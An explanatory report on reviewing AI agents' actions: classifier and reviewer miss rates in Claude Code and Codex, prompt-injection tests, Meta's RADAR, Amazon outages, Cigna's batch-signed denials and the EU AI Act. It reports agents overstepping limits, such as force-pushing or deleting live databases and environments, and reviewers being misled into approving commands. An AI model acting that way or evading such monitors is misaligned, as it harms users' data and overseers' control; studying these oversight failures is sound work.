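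The total includes attacks that Anthropic studied while making the changes. Apollo's separate set is a fairer test because Anthropic never received it. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original also missed 12% of that set, the improved classifier missed about 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic does not say how the changes affected false positives, and it warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

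In a third evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence about which reviewer is better, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models without a reviewer. Auto-review made a large difference to Codex, where 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with the sandbox and reviewer switched off. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version might have done better.

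### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest published miss rate for auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for routine operational work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. Each request had a clear purpose but often left its exact scope unclear. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where colleagues had jobs with similar names.

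Ji and colleagues defined in advance which items each request covered. They ran the requests in isolated copies of the systems, and Claude Opus judged each of the agent's 253 changes against the definition for that request. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

| Actions counted | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
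| The 160 that the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

Auto mode doesn't review edits to project files, which explains part of the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17%. It skips these edits because programmers can usually inspect and reverse them with version control. In this test, the edits made up 36.8% of the actions, and some project files held records of live operations, so an edit could do real damage. Excluding the edits lowers the miss rate to 70.3%, which accounts for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two studies.

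Most of the remaining difference between the two rates probably comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic's 52 actions arose in ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side so that a small misreading of the request would lead to the wrong one. They stress that the rates are not directly comparable and that the difference reflects the workload, not a flaw in Anthropic's measurement. The classifier may also have lacked information it needed, such as a list of jobs and their owners, because Claude Code withholds tool results from it.

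The 81% therefore doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in everyday use, but it does show that the classifier had trouble with cases it was designed for. Anthropic's article on auto mode's design gives "cancel my job" and "clean up old branches" as requests where it would stop an agent from overreaching. In the test, 17 of 32 harmful actions got through in tasks involving jobs, and 17 of 22 in tasks involving branches. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no check, a difference of four tasks.

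Both products have changed since the spring. Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the company published the 17% miss rate, and by late November it ran on Sonnet 5 by default. The default rules now also cover writes to a shared computing cluster that go beyond what the user named, so a repeat of the test could well give a lower miss rate. On every plan, new interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode, except in organisations under the health-privacy settings, where they still start with prompts. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most other Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

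OpenAI's April figures came from a reviewer running GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to its release notes, OpenAI removed that model from Codex on 31 August for users who sign in with ChatGPT. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Terra as a general replacement but does not mention Auto-review in the notice. The April figures may describe a reviewer that many users no longer have.

### Mistakes that agent and reviewer share

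One objection to automated review is that the reviewer may repeat the agent's mistake. By default, a Claude model reviews Claude's actions, and Codex's reviewer is a Codex agent. The misses that Anthropic examined fit this objection. For example, both the agent and the classifier took "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force push.

Shared mistakes could also make a reviewer look better on synthetic tests than it is in real use. Test designers write actions that are meant to be harmful, but a real agent's harmful actions are ones that seemed reasonable to a model similar to the reviewer. This may be one reason why auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions but only 5.7% of the synthetic leaks, though the two sets also contain different kinds of harm.

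Trębacz and colleagues reply that the roles differ even if the models are alike. The main agent has to finish a task, so it is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Anthropic responds by withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer. Both measures are good defences against a reviewer that favours finishing the task or accepts a persuasive excuse, but neither would help much where both models misunderstand the user's words in the same way.

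Using a reviewer from another company might help, and recent versions of Claude Code let users choose a different model for the classifier. But *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a type of harm for which this is not enough. The study tested Claude Code's auto mode with an agent running GLM-5.3-Flash and a classifier running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool whose code also deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and 71.6% when the agent ran without approval.

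Each task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command, differing only in the code inside the tool. A reviewer that reads only the request and command cannot tell the two apart, no matter which company trained it.

### Running the command before deciding

Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system, Caper, that gives the reviewer this missing evidence:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
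2. It runs the proposed command there with the network switched off and records what the command does. The agent does not yet receive the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, secrets read and attempted connections.
4. A reviewing model compares these effects with the user's request. If it approves, Caper keeps the result and passes on the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

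With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with hidden damage, and the reviewer blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins, so making the reviewer stricter would have been a poor substitute for giving it better information. In one task, a command that was supposed to update a database also dropped three of its tables. The report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

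On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm fell to 6.7% with Caper, compared with 14.8% under auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. A typical decision took about three seconds. These results are promising, but Caper's designers ran the test themselves, ran each task only once, and did not include an attacker who had adapted to the system.

A trial run cannot show what the force push would do. With the network off, the command would fail when it tried to connect, and the report would list the destination but not whose work the push would erase. The same is true of the request that deleted PocketOS's database at Railway. For actions on other companies' systems, a reviewer still has to judge the request before anyone can observe its effects.

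### Combining a sandbox with a reviewer

Auto-review examines only requests to leave the sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot, 92.8% of the actions ran without review, and such actions can also do harm, for instance by deleting a developer's unsaved work in the project folder. Wu, Chen and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison partly because most of the damage in their tasks would never have reached its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues accept this limit and add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. They recommend separate monitoring that includes the agent's written reasoning.

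There is also no guarantee that the reviewer will judge correctly the requests it does examine. In OpenAI's own tests, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI does not expect this kind of system ever to give a firm guarantee. Claude Code's auto mode offers no guarantee either. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A deny rule stays in force because ordinary software applies it.

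A sandbox is also ordinary software, which makes it useful alongside a reviewer that sometimes errs. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own setup, in which administrators set limits that employees cannot override. The agent can reach expected websites without approval, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and cannot reach blocked ones such as Pastebin, a site for sharing text publicly. Simple rules allow routine commands, such as reading a pull request, while Auto-review judges the remaining requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI also logs what users asked, what the agent did and which actions the reviewer approved. When a security tool raises an alert, another AI agent examines those logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

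Claude Code can combine a sandbox and a classifier in a similar way. A command in the sandbox has no network access by default, so the agent has to list the sites the command needs. The classifier reviews the command and the list, and if it approves them, that command alone can access those sites.

Where a company sets the sandbox's boundary determines how much work the reviewer has to do. If many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox before configuring the reviewer to approve them. An administrator might add one folder to the sandbox or permit the exact command that runs a project's tests. Permitting every Python command would reduce the workload much further but remove most of the protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had permitted every Python command.

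Allowing a website can also leave a gap. If PocketOS had put Railway on a list of allowed websites because its agent needed the service every day, a network policy like OpenAI's would have let the deletion request through without review. Under Anthropic's narrower rules, trusting a service lets the agent send it data but does not authorise destructive operations, though this distinction still depends on the classifier's judgement. An access key with narrower permissions would have stopped the request even if the reviewer had approved it.

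## Code review at Meta: sorting a growing queue by risk

An automated reviewer such as auto mode judges one command at a time, but a coding agent mainly produces code that will run later, often for other people. A colleague normally reviews that code, asks for corrections and accepts it before it becomes part of the shared software. Changes waiting for this code review form a queue before release. They can wait longer than a refund can, because code has no effect until it is released. A team can also usually revert (remove) a bad change after release, but this does not recover orders already lost because of it.

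Agents have lengthened this queue at Meta. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that over one year the average change released by a person grew by 105.9% in significant lines of code, while each developer produced 51% more changes a month. Those increases imply roughly three times as much code per developer. The paper attributes over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to agents. Over the same year, the share of changes that reviewers dealt with within 24 hours fell, though the paper does not say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

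Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which releases some low-risk changes without a human reviewer and leaves the rest to people.

### Two changes on the same morning

Many of the changes in RADAR come from RACER, an agent that handles well-defined programming chores. It works from runbooks, each a saved set of instructions for one kind of job. At the time of the study, it was releasing about 3,000 changes a week. For example, one RACER change might delete a function that no other code uses, and another might alter how long users stay logged in.

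| Stage | Deleting unused code | Changing the login |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Passes: the runbook has a clean record and is on a list of trusted ones | Passes: the runbook has a clean record but is not on the list |
| Daily limit | Passes | Passes |
| Risk score | Passes: among the safest 50% of changes | Fails: not among the safest 20% |
| AI review | Passes: removing dead code counts as safe | Would also fail: users might be able to bypass the login |
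| Deterministic tests | Pass | Would pass |
| Outcome | Release after a delay | Human review |

A change that fails any check goes to a person. The eligibility rules depend on what wrote the change. A conventional program that renames something the same way everywhere needs only one approval for all its changes, because its output is predictable. A language model's output varies, so RADAR checks each of its changes separately. A runbook must also have caused no production incidents for 60 days, had few changes reverted or rejected, and had enough changes released to judge it by. RADAR excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents cannot alter Meta's testing systems without human oversight.

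The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the code itself. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A suspected bug or security hole disqualifies the change. The deterministic tests are ordinary software, so a persuasive description cannot influence them, but they cover only problems somebody thought to test for.

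Daily limits reduce the damage when an agent repeats a fault. Meta caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, with higher limits for those with a good safety record. If a runbook with a limit of 10 has a flaw that passes every check, it can make at most 10 flawed changes on the first day. Approved changes from agents then wait for a set period during which a person can still reject them, but like Railway's 48 hours, this delay helps only if somebody looks at the changes in that time.

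RADAR is stricter with code that people wrote. By default, only the safest 5% qualifies, and the author can release it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change passes a further set of checks, RADAR waives that review. Departments can set their own thresholds, and one effectively skips the risk score for changes from bots and relies on the AI reviewer, so the number of independent checks varies within the company.

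### How far a risk score can direct attention

Meta's Diff Risk Score is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of every 1,000 changes caused an incident, the score would sort them like this:

| | Changes | Cause an incident | Rate |
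|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 900 | 4 | 0.44% |

Most of the flagged changes are harmless, so the score would be a poor basis for rejecting code, but it works much better for choosing what people should read. About one in 17 flagged changes is harmful, compared with one in 100 in the full queue. Seeing harmful changes more often may also help reviewers stay attentive, if people miss harmful permission requests partly because they are rare.

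Reading less is safer only if people then read much better. Let $r$ be the share of harmful changes that reviewers catch when they read all 1,000, and $s$ the share they catch when they read only the flagged 100. Sorting catches more when

$$6s > 10r, \quad \text{or} \quad s > 1.67r$$

If reviewers catch 30% of harmful changes when they read everything, they would have to catch more than 50% of those in the smaller queue for sorting to improve the total. This seems achievable, since they would have ten times as long for each change. But if they already caught more than 60%, sorting could not match that, because four of the ten harmful changes would never reach them. RADAR also applies its AI reviewer and tests to the changes it might release, which could catch some of those four. Adams and colleagues do not report how many incident-causing changes people catch with or without sorting.

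### Why RADAR's changes cause fewer incidents

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 code changes and released 331,720 of them, handling as many as 25,000 a day. Staff reverted the changes it released one third as often as other changes, and these changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often.

RADAR selects the safest changes and leaves people the difficult ones, so these ratios do not show that it reviews code better than people do. In the table above, the incident rate is 13.5 times lower among unflagged changes, even if the same people review both groups with equal care. RADAR's other rules exclude further risky changes, so a large part of the fiftyfold difference could come from selection. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

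The ratios also depend on what Meta counted. Adams and colleagues divide reverts and incidents by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it did not release. They do not make clear whether they counted only the reverts and incidents caused by changes RADAR released. If so, dividing by the released changes alone would raise both rates by 61%. RADAR's revert rate would then be about half that of other changes, and its incident rate about one thirty-first, which would still be good results.

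According to a footnote, domain experts examined all the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", presumably meaning that a reviewer would have missed the faults too. If so, this finding is more relevant than the ratios to the comparison with people. However, experts who know how a fault turned out cannot easily judge what a colleague would have noticed beforehand.

Meta could test the comparison directly by randomly selecting a tenth of the changes that RADAR would otherwise release and sending them to human reviewers. Both groups would then be equally risky on average. Because incidents are rare, the test would need a large number of changes, which Meta has.

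The finding about the risk threshold has a similar problem. Meta relaxed the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased output without making the system less safe. However, they give no approval rate from before the change, and their incident and revert ratios combine all 535,290 changes. The added risk from the looser threshold may be small, but it can't be measured from these figures.

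They also claim that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change "by over 330%" compared with human review, but a duration cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human review took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time 77% shorter, or 3.3 times as long, which would make it 70% shorter. They do not report the underlying times, which would show which reading is correct.

On either reading, faster review explains only a small part of the difference. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Because review time cannot exceed total closing time, this reduction accounts for less than a quarter of the reduction in closing time. Much of the rest may reflect easier changes, which need fewer corrections from their authors.

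### Twice the output with less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at another company, a mid-sized software firm, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted changes per engineer within a year. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

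The company's total output grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages understate how much code now goes without human review, because the total amount of code also grew. The following estimate starts from 100 changes in early 2025. It is rough because the percentages and the growth in volume do not cover exactly the same months.

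| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that the typical reviewer handled most of the extra load with less scrutiny, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading and simple changes may need no comment.

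Waiting times followed a similar pattern. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours from start to finish, and that figure later fell. For changes that received a written human comment, however, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that human review had not become faster and that the company recovered its speed by having work bypass it.

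The company's quality measures changed little. The share of changes that developers merged, or accepted into the shared code, fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts declined slightly. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-authored change than after another change, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same margin. The increase in bug fixes therefore seems to reflect more activity in general.

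This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the new code had been breaking constantly, people would probably have reverted more of it. The merge rate is weaker evidence because it measures how many changes pass review, and review had become easier to pass, which could raise the rate even if the code was no better.

A steady revert rate also hides growth in the number of failures. If volume triples, staff have about three times as many reverts to deal with. Counting reverts and quick fixes also misses other harms, including undiscovered security holes and code that becomes harder to maintain over several years. The study included no incident data, so it cannot show whether customers experienced more failures.

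The company was unusually favourable to AI: it set no limits on spending for coding tools and had many new projects, so its doubling of output may not be typical. Its experience with review could still be common wherever output grows faster than the number of reviewers. He and colleagues recommend tracking which code people no longer read and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. RADAR's eligibility rules are one way to make that decision explicit.

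### OpenAI's choice of few false alarms

Automated review can also help a person who still makes the decision. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that automatically checks every proposed change at OpenAI. By October 2025, it also handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. It can read the whole project and run code, which helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms than a reviewer that saw only the changed lines.

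OpenAI deliberately accepted more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the comment is right, $S$ is what catching a real bug saves, $V$ is the effort of having a person check the comment, and $F$ is the harm done by a false alarm. Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes, a false alarm wastes another ten in lost concentration, and a real bug would take an hour to repair later. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take ten hours to repair, the threshold falls to about 2.5%. A reviewer that followed this formula would report a possible threat to the customer database but not an equally doubtful point of style.

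The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex writes entirely by itself. Authors edit the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code that people wrote. Developers therefore seem to find many of the comments useful, but these figures do not measure how often the reviewer misses faults. The 64% of agent-written changes without a comment include both sound code and code whose faults the reviewer missed.

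The tests of missed bugs have a related limitation because they include only problems that people had already confirmed. On these problems, the reviewer's performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code when it had less computing time. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make, but the bugs in the AI-written code may also have been harder to find.

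Meta can be more cautious than OpenAI because a person reads any change that RADAR's AI reviewer flags as risky, so a false alarm leads only to one ordinary review. OpenAI's reviewer sends its warnings to a developer, who may start ignoring the tool if too many are false. Its less cautious approach makes sense for an assistant, but it would be dangerous in a system that released every change the reviewer didn't flag. Trębacz and colleagues warn about this, calling over-reliance "a serious risk" and describing the reviewer as a support tool.

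### Senior sign-off at Amazon

Amazon's retail site and app went down for nearly six hours in March 2026 after a software code error, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. The Financial Times then reported a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change, as described in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denied requiring this (Fortune, 2026), but Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats additional senior reviews as Amazon's response, so the existence and scope of the rule remain in dispute.

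The cause is also disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon says that only one recent incident involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. But the company also says that an engineer in that incident followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

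The best argument for such a rule is that a senior engineer might have recognised the outdated advice. But a reviewer who saw only the resulting change might have seen no sign that it was based on an old page. A rule limited to AI-written code would not have applied, since Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

Three months later, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on people to approve agents' actions. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he predicts that reviewers will do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compares them to a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but fewer after weeks of false alarms. Brandwine argues from experience and analogy and gives no measurements from Amazon, but the decline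 he describes resembles the one in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

In his alternative, fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the system narrows those permissions further for each task. Every agent also has its own identity in the logs, linked to the person who deployed it, and that person remains responsible for what it does. This responsibility gives people a reason to limit their agents, but they are held responsible only after an outage, so preventing one depends on the permissions.

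In December 2025, according to Particle News, Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, deleted and recreated a live environment, causing an outage of about 13 hours. Amazon blamed the user's access settings, and AWS added mandatory reviews and training. Permissions that blocked deletion could have stopped Kiro even if a tired reviewer had approved its plan. Permissions help less with ordinary code review, because an agent allowed to submit a change to the checkout page can submit a faulty one.

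Brandwine's position leaves room for senior review. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* reports that he objects to human approval at high speed, and Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului* reports that Amazon would keep human approval where it is absolutely necessary. The disputed rule would conflict with his position mainly because it covers every AI-assisted change, which may soon be nearly every change.

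In He and colleagues' figures, there are 44 changes per developer a month, 90% of them AI-authored. At that rate, a senior engineer who approved the work of five colleagues would receive about ten changes each working day, or more than three hours of reading at 20 minutes each. If the engineer received only the riskiest tenth, there would be about one a day. But if the company's risk score performed like Meta's example, 40% of the changes that cause incidents would then never reach the engineer.

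## Human sign-off required by law: insurance claims and the EU AI Act

Amazon can narrow or drop a rule on senior approval whenever it likes, but the law in many US states requires a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors reviewing claims for Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

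At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". According to ProPublica, it works like this:

1. A patient has a test, and Cigna receives a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
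2. Software compares the two codes with a list of the procedures that Cigna accepts for each condition.
3. If the codes match the list, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 took ten seconds.
6. The patient receives a letter with the doctor's signature and can appeal.

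Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. Cost helps explain why. An ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, since a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then reviewed it, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting about 17,800 extra denials a year and savings of roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Fully reviewing each claim would have cost more than it saved, so the plan made financial sense only if the doctors spent almost no time on each one.

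Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, so a doctor who stopped to read the claims would have looked slow. One doctor had rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had designed the process to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna says its doctors reviewed the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim before approving a denial. It also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. In a statement quoted by Hilton in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company adds that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

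Even if Cigna's description is right, its doctors could check claims against the policy but would often have had too little information to judge whether a particular patient needed the test.

### A doctor who "pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. They alleged that Cigna's insurance policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, but that software decided in practice. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because doctors used the software. The court disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

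At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The court also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Patients can therefore challenge how Cigna reached its decision even if they fail to show that it owed them money.

One plaintiff in the Cigna case withdrew in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and an earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

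Some states have set more detailed rules for the doctor's role. The plaintiffs rely on an older section of California's health code, which reserves decisions on medical necessity for licensed professionals. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, adds that the professional must consider the patient's history and circumstances, and it covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, using independent medical judgement. Texas bars automated systems from making these denials, wholly or partly.

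A signature based only on two codes would be hard to defend under California's newer wording. But none of the three laws sets a minimum time per case, and a doctor can open a file without reading it. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their staff's medical claims themselves, because a federal law, ERISA, governs those plans.

### What carries over from fixed rules to agents

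PxDx is rule-based software, not an AI agent. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) even denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The software applies a list that people wrote. It can't choose a different tool or pursue a task in an unexpected way, and the same pair of codes always gives the same result.

That consistency makes a fixed list much easier to oversee than an agent. If the entry for the nerve test is wrong, a doctor can find the mistake by studying that one entry, and fixing it corrects all 17,800 denials a year. A language model's output varies, which is why Meta's RADAR checks each change separately. Signing 50 decisions together is therefore harder to justify for an agent than for PxDx.

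The problems with the reviewers would remain almost unchanged if an insurer replaced the list with an agent that reads the records, decides and drafts the letter. Its doctors would receive a reasoned case for each denial. That might help them if they had ten minutes to review it, but with only a few seconds they would be signing a more persuasive document with no more opportunity to disagree with it. The insurer would also still have a financial reason to keep the review short.

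### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. It also covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but does not mention a private insurer's handling of claims. The online shop's refund agent would not count as high-risk. PxDx probably would not either, since the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

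It does cover public bodies that use AI to decide who is entitled to healthcare benefits. Suppose that a public health fund has an AI system that proposes which reimbursements to refuse, and an official signs each refusal. Article 14 lists what the official must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to | For a proposed refusal, this would take |
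|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Training, and figures across many cases, such as a sudden rise in refusals |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training, and ideally feedback on errors the official has missed |
| Interpret the output correctly | The system's reasons and the patient's file |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Authority to order payment, and time to reach a different view |
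| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop button or similar procedure, and a plan for the claims that then pile up |

The developer must build the system so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26, the organisation using it must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but it only requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, and awareness alone may not prevent it.

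A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, so the waiver can cover some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

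A second reviewer helps most when both reviewers are attentive and judge independently. If each wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, both accept 4%. But two people as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved 86% of dangerous commands, would both accept about 75%. Two reviewers who see the same misleading photograph may also make the same mistake, so either rate could be higher.

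These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act also instructs the European Commission to publish guidelines on applying Article 14, but such guidelines do not bind the courts, which have yet to interpret the article.

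### Whether a few seconds could be enough

Article 14 sets no minimum review time, and a company could argue that it requires only the ability to oversee. The health fund's official might have completed the training, have the authority to overrule the system and have access to a stop button, which would formally meet most of the requirements in the table.

The argument fails on the third row, and probably on the fourth. If interpreting a refusal correctly means comparing the system's reasons with a patient's file, nobody can do it in 1.2 seconds. The official could override the output at random, but an override needs some basis. The article requires effective oversight, so an organisation that relied on this official to catch wrong refusals would probably fail to comply.

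The fund might have a stronger argument if it relied on oversight other than case-by-case approval. Apart from the biometric rule, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. An official could monitor the overall pattern of refusals, read a few hundred files properly each month and stop the system when its error rate rises. A quick glance at each remaining case would then matter little, but the fund would have to be honest about which activity was the oversight.

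EU data protection law already contains a similar test, restricting decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities said that a token human gesture does not avoid this restriction, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who never has time to change a decision would probably count as a token gesture.

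### Can sign-off make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting and correcting an algorithm's errors. Yet the requirement makes a doubtful algorithm look safe, so a government can adopt it without showing that it works. When it fails, the blame tends to fall on the official who signed rather than on the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

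Green proposes reversing the order. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision, then show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could review the justification and evidence before the system went into use.

Green wrote about governments, but Cigna's defence in court shows how his argument applies to a company. Cigna pointed to the doctors who used the software as proof that doctors made the decisions. Without their signatures, Cigna would have had to defend the claim that a list of codes could decide medical necessity. Green wants organisations to answer at the start whether such a claim is true.

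A good reply to Green is that catching errors is only one purpose of human review. People affected by a decision may also need someone who can explain it, reconsider it and answer for it. ProPublica reported that Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to document one. He then went to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna paid more than seven months after the test. The reviewer corrected a refusal that the first Cigna doctor had signed, probably because the reviewer had the record, enough time and no stake in the result.

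The requirement also let patients hold Cigna to account. Its policies promised a doctor's decision, so patients could ask a court to enforce that promise even if they could not prove that their treatment was covered. They could not have done so if the policies had said that software would decide.

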